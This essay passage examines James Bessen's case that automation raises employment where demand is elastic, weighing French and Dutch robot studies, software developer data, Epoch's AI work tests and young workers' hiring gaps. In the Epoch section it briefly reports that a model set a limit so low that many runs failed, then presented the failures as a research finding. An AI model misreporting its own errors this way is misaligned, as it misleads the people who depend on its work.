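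The policy guide distinguishes two versions of the fear of mass unemployment. In the strong version, automation reduces employment at the firms or industries that adopt it. In the weak version, employment still grows, but more slowly than it would have without automation. The guide rejects the strong version because automating firms grow faster than others, and concludes from a review of eleven studies that the evidence does not support the weak version either. But the slowdown around automation events matches the weak version's prediction, at least for the firms themselves. The researchers do not claim that automation caused the slowdown, since a firm's growth could have slowed for other reasons.

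Job growth at firms that automate doesn't show whether their industry gains jobs, because those firms may be taking business from competitors. Suppose two firms employ 100 people each. One automates, cuts its prices and grows to 110 workers, while the other loses customers and shrinks to 85. A study of automating firms would find a 10 percent increase in employment, although the industry has lost five jobs.

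Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, found this pattern in French manufacturing. Of the 55,390 firms in their data, only 598 bought robots between 2010 and 2015, but those firms accounted for 20 percent of manufacturing employment. Their employment grew by about 11 percent relative to similar firms in the same industry. To estimate the effect on competitors, the researchers measured how much each firm's sales overlapped with those of robot buyers. A firm's employment fell by 2.5 percent when robot adoption among its competitors was 10 percentage points higher.

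They then added the two effects together. For a 20-percentage-point increase in robot adoption, about the amount in their data, growth at the adopting firms raised industry employment by 0.7 percent and losses at competitors lowered it by 3.9 percent, for a net fall of 3.2 percent. This figure leaves out any jobs that higher productivity created in other industries, so it can't show that France as a whole lost jobs. It also rests on correlations, and the firms that bought robots may have been about to expand anyway.

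Bessen does not appear to have replied to the French study, but its results are compatible with his demand model. Demand for many manufactured goods in a rich country is probably close to satiated, and in that case he would expect automation to reduce employment in the industry. The results still undercut the use of growing firms as evidence that automation creates jobs.

His own research on software raises the same difficulty. In *Shocking Technology* (2019), Bessen and Righi studied large investments in custom software, mostly by American listed companies, between 1990 and 2012. They used LinkedIn profiles to find years in which the share of software developers in a firm's workforce grew by more than 30 percent. After such a year, productivity rose by about 5 percent, revenue by 11 percent and employment by 7 percent on average. Under the ε − 1 rule, these employment and productivity figures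 imply an elasticity of demand of about 2.4. But demand for one firm's product is more elastic than demand for the whole industry's, because a firm that cuts its price also attracts its competitors' customers. The 7 percent rise in employment at these firms is therefore not necessarily a gain for the industry.

Bessen and Righi found little or no job growth in mature industries, as Bessen's model predicts, and weaker growth in recent years than in earlier ones. They also found that profits rose and labor's share of revenue fell, which cannot happen in Bessen's simple model.

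*Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) suggests that the average loss in Bessen's Dutch data may hide gains for some workers. The researchers followed Dutch industrial workers from 2009 to 2020 and separated those whose tasks robots can do, such as routine blue-collar work, from the rest. After a firm adopted robots, wages fell by about 5.4 percent for the first group and rose by about 3.4 percent for the others. When the researchers allowed for lasting differences between individual workers, the effects shrank to a loss of 1 percent and a gain of 1.5 percent. Much of the original gap existed because adopting firms already employed people with higher earning potential in jobs that robots don't do. As in France, employment grew at the adopting firms and fell at their competitors.

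### How Bessen reads the results

In Bessen's best-known examples, workers seem to adapt as technology changes their jobs. Bank tellers move from counting cash to advising customers. In BU Law's *Automation Doesn’t Mean Automatic Unemployment*, he recalls that after he developed desktop publishing software in the 1980s, many typesetters learned to use computers and became desktop publishers. The Dutch results weaken this part of his argument, because a job can survive automation even if the person who held it does not keep it. Firms that automated did hire new people, though not enough at first to replace everyone who left, and experienced workers were the ones who lost income.

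These findings are consistent with Bessen's claim that automation will not cause mass unemployment, since the extra departures were few and gradual. But they can't confirm it, because the workers at automating firms and those in the comparison group lived in the same economy. If automation had made jobs harder to find for everyone, both groups would have suffered, and the difference between them would not have shown it.

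Bessen thinks the results show that people worry about the wrong problem. In Gizmodo's *There’s an Automation Crisis Underway Right Now, It’s Just Mostly Invisible*, he said that the real damage is to people "who are being hurt by this right now", some of whom still had no job five years later. He told BU Law that the losses were "not the robocalypse", but workers had suffered "substantial economic pain".

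He therefore wants governments to make it easier to change jobs. The policy guide recommends retraining, help moving to places with more work, and temporary income support. It also criticizes noncompete agreements, which stop employees from leaving for a competitor. In Brookings' *How Will Automation Impact Middle-Class Jobs?* (2020), Bessen added work-study programs and better unemployment benefits. The presidential candidate Andrew Yang was then promoting a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Bessen said automation did not make one necessary, though there might be other reasons for it. He also objects to the American practice of tying health insurance to employment, which makes losing a job more costly.

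These proposals follow from his diagnosis, but the Dutch study measured losses and did not test any remedy. Retraining looks least promising for the older workers who lost the most, because they have fewer years left to use new skills. Income support would suit them better, but the Dutch system was already generous by American standards and still replaced very little of what workers lost.

### Applying the results elsewhere

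Bessen told Gizmodo that the findings would roughly apply to the United States, perhaps with somewhat higher losses. The Dutch results may be a better guide to the size of American losses than to their timing. Almost all the incumbent workers in the study had permanent contracts, which make dismissal expensive in the Netherlands, and the 2020 draft gives this as one possible reason why they left gradually. Most American employers can dismiss workers much more easily, so workers could lose their jobs sooner after the same investment. American workers would also have less generous benefits.

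The results are even harder to apply to generative AI. The data end in 2016, six years before ChatGPT appeared, and exclude finance, where much of the work is office work of the kind AI can now do. The method also relies on large, occasional payments to outside specialists, so a firm could change how its staff work by giving them an AI subscription without having an automation event. And because the study follows people who already had jobs, it can't detect losses among applicants whom an automating firm never hires. This is a serious gap because much of the concern about AI is about young workers.

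## Whether AI will follow the historical pattern

Bessen's argument from history applies to AI only if people keep doing part of the work and buyers want much more of whatever AI makes cheaper. Critics doubt that either condition will hold, and some also think AI is improving too fast for the old pattern to repeat.

### Complete automation

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, studies what would happen if AI could do every task that people can. In 2024 he and Donghyun Suh modeled the approach to that point as a race between automation, which takes tasks away from workers, and investment in new capital, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. In their model, wages can keep rising if there are always harder tasks for people to move on to, but they collapse if machines can do all of them.

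Bessen conceded in 2018 that demand can't protect jobs once machines replace people completely, but he thought automation would stay partial for another 10 or 20 years because the AI of the time "fails miserably" at many of the tasks people do. The likely exceptions were some drivers and warehouse workers. In other occupations he expected something like what had happened in law, where software that searches documents for evidence had spread while the number of paralegals rose.

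That description of AI is now out of date. The business professor Mollick (2026) tried Anthropic's newest model in November and, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He added that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested whether AI could do the work of staff at Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. They gave six leading models tasks that employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The best two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit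 so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 could already make an acceptable basic chart most of the time, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

Epoch tested six newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard for an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 came closest, averaging 82 percent, and two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

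Bessen's premise therefore still holds, but by a smaller margin than in 2018, because someone has to find and fix Fable 5.2's mistakes. As in weaving, the small amount of work left to humans keeps them employed. That work may not last, since Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points between October and November, though the two rounds may not be comparable.

Partial automation can also remove most of the jobs in an office. The White House Council of Economic Advisers had a staff of about 35 when Jason Furman chaired it under President Obama. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of that staff's work. He thinks AI could do 95 percent of the job he had there as a junior staffer under President Clinton. Furman says this is not complete automation, and by Bessen's definition he is right. But if ten people can do the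 work of 35, all 35 jobs would survive only if the White House wanted 3.5 times as much economic advice.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people will keep an essential part of most knowledge work however capable AI becomes. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), they divide software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone has tested and takes responsibility for. AI has taken over much of the coding, but that was never the main constraint, since earlier studies had put coding at 9 to 61 percent of developers' time. Deciding is harder to automate because once a company can leave a decision to AI, so can its competitors, and people then compete by making harder decisions.

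Their argument about delivery is less secure. They say people must check the work partly because today's AI is unreliable, but better models could be more reliable. If so, they expect law and professional norms to keep people accountable. They may be right, but those jobs would then depend on political choices, and a law requiring a person to be responsible for the work would not necessarily require many people.

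### Speed

According to Bessen, Martin Ford argues that computing power grows exponentially, so AI will improve fast enough to cause unemployment. Bessen again replies that the speed of improvement affects only how fast employment changes, not whether it rises or falls.

This is correct at any given moment in his model, but elasticity falls as prices fall, so faster progress also brings satiation sooner. Suppose demand for a product becomes inelastic once the labor needed to make it has halved. That takes about 18 years if productivity grows 3.9 percent a year, 12 years at 6 percent, and less than four at 20 percent. Bessen assumed in 2018 that where AI served the same markets as earlier computers, elasticities would fall only modestly over the next 10 or 20 years. That assumption is safe only if AI cuts costs gradually. The model also leaves out the time buyers need to find uses for cheaper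 products and the time workers need to retrain.

So far, businesses have adopted AI more slowly than AI has improved. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites a Census Bureau survey in which about 20 percent of firms used AI. Only 5 percent reported any effect on employment, and gains were as common as losses. Between 2022 and 2026, the unemployment rate rose by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. If AI were already destroying office jobs on a large scale, unemployment should have risen clearly more among the most exposed workers. These figures predate the release of the strongest current models, so they are of little use for predicting the next few years.

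Companies that blame layoffs on AI may be exaggerating. In a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59 percent of US hiring managers admitted to emphasizing AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounds better than financial trouble. In March 2025, New York State began asking companies whether AI was behind their mass layoffs. By late May 2026, one company, Nespresso, had said yes, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers involved. Companies may have reasons not to report AI as a cause, and layoff figures would not include any effect that comes through reduced hiring.

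### Demand for software

Software is a good test of whether demand is elastic enough, because developers adopted AI early and it now writes much of their code. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, reports that the United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Inflation-adjusted software output per developer grew 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew faster, at about 9.3 percent a year, so employers needed more developers even though each one produced more.

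The figures in the last step can't show that AI created the demand. Software output equals the number of developers times output per developer, so if the number of developers rose, output must have grown faster than output per developer, whatever the cause.

Bessen does not state which years the 9.3 percent annual growth in output covers. If it covers 2022 to 2025, when output per developer grew 6.0 percent a year, the number of developers grew about 3.1 percent a year (1.093 ÷ 1.060). That is roughly 200,000 people in three years, about half the increase he reports up to February 2026. If it covers 2003 to 2025, when output per developer grew about 4.3 percent a year, the number of developers grew about 4.8 percent a year. The longer period seems to fit better, but output grew faster than productivity in either case.

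An estimate of elasticity would have to separate the demand created by lower prices from demand that would have arisen anyway. In the 2022 to 2025 figures, the elasticity is about 1.5 if cheaper software explains all the growth in output. But if other causes, such as rising incomes or the AI investment boom, contributed more than 3.3 of the 9.3 points of growth, the elasticity is below 1, and better tools alone would have reduced the number of developers. In the figures for the longer period, other causes would have to contribute more than 5 points for the elasticity to fall below 1.

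Bessen's better evidence is the long-term record. Since 2003, developers have gained cloud computing, automated testing and a great deal of free open-source code. Output per developer was about 2.5 times as high in 2025 as in 2003, yet developer employment grew. He finds it hard to see why another 50 percent productivity gain from AI would reduce the number of developers.

Bessen says software developers would lose jobs if people stopped wanting new or better software, as happened with cloth, or if software could be made without any human labor. He expects neither soon, because people still have to design new products and verify that the software does what they intended. He also warns that other occupations, where demand is less elastic, "might be at risk of substantial loss of jobs".

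Narayanan and Kapoor agree that demand for software is highly elastic. Farm machinery reduced farm employment because people can eat only so much, but Narayanan and Kapoor see no limit in sight to the uses of software. Yet they also cite an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that employment of US software engineers, though still growing, has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT appeared than it would have without AI. Bessen and his Dutch coauthors called this kind of slowdown the weak version of the fear of automation. If AI has made developers more productive and slowed the growth in their jobs, the ε − 1 rule implies that demand has so far been inelastic.

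The slowdown has other possible explanations. The Federal Reserve study does not count developers who left to work for themselves. Some employers may also have cut back before AI had made anyone more productive. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21 percent had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2 percent because of AI they had put to use.

AI also speeds up coding much more than the release of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. Developers who adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180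 percent more commits (saved batches of changes), but worked on only 50 percent more projects and put out only 30 percent more releases.

The researchers attribute the drop to the human work still needed to review, test and launch the software. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and that work, which means that when one becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to the other, producers shift the mix toward it by only about 2.5 percent. With an elasticity this low, even unlimited free code would raise final output by a limited amount.

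This supports Bessen's view that automation is still partial. A 30 percent gain in finished software is also modest by the industry's standards, equal to about seven years' growth at the rate before ChatGPT.

The study's evidence on demand is less favorable to Bessen's view. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the supply of new apps broadly increased, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. This is consistent with satiated demand, since people have limited time to spend on apps. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or users haven't found them yet. They also leave out software that companies buy or build for their own use, which is a large omission because most software engineers work for companies outside the software industry. Demand for business software could still be elastic even if demand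 for phone apps is satiated.

### Young workers

The total number of developers can grow while beginners find it harder to get a first job. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10 percent in the others. Employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

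Employers seem to have hired fewer young people, with little sign that they dismissed more. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people use it more to assist workers. The researchers suggest that AI reproduces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through practice, and that beginners have mostly textbook knowledge.

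Rising interest rates are the main rival explanation for the fall in hiring. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and SIEPR cites two studies in which hiring in occupations exposed to AI started to fall between those dates. AI could do little office work at the time. Hiring may also have fallen because many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and because remote work makes it harder for beginners to learn on the job. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for influences like these, the decline among young workers was not notable until 2024. SIEPR concludes that other causes probably drove the early fall in hiring and that AI is a more plausible cause from 2024 on.

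The newer data strengthen the case for some effect from AI. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations. But it shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys, so the 19 percent figure may overstate the problem. They describe their findings as patterns and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

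Bessen's 2026 report does not break down developers by age. Judging by his framework, he would probably call this a disruptive transition, compatible with growing overall employment. It differs from the disruption he found in the Netherlands, where experienced workers lost income after automation and recent hires did not. The remedies he proposed there suit beginners less well, because someone who has never had a job may not qualify for unemployment benefits and has no old occupation to retrain from. Today's experienced developers learned to judge code partly by writing it in junior jobs, so if companies stop hiring beginners, they will eventually run short of people who can check what AI produces.
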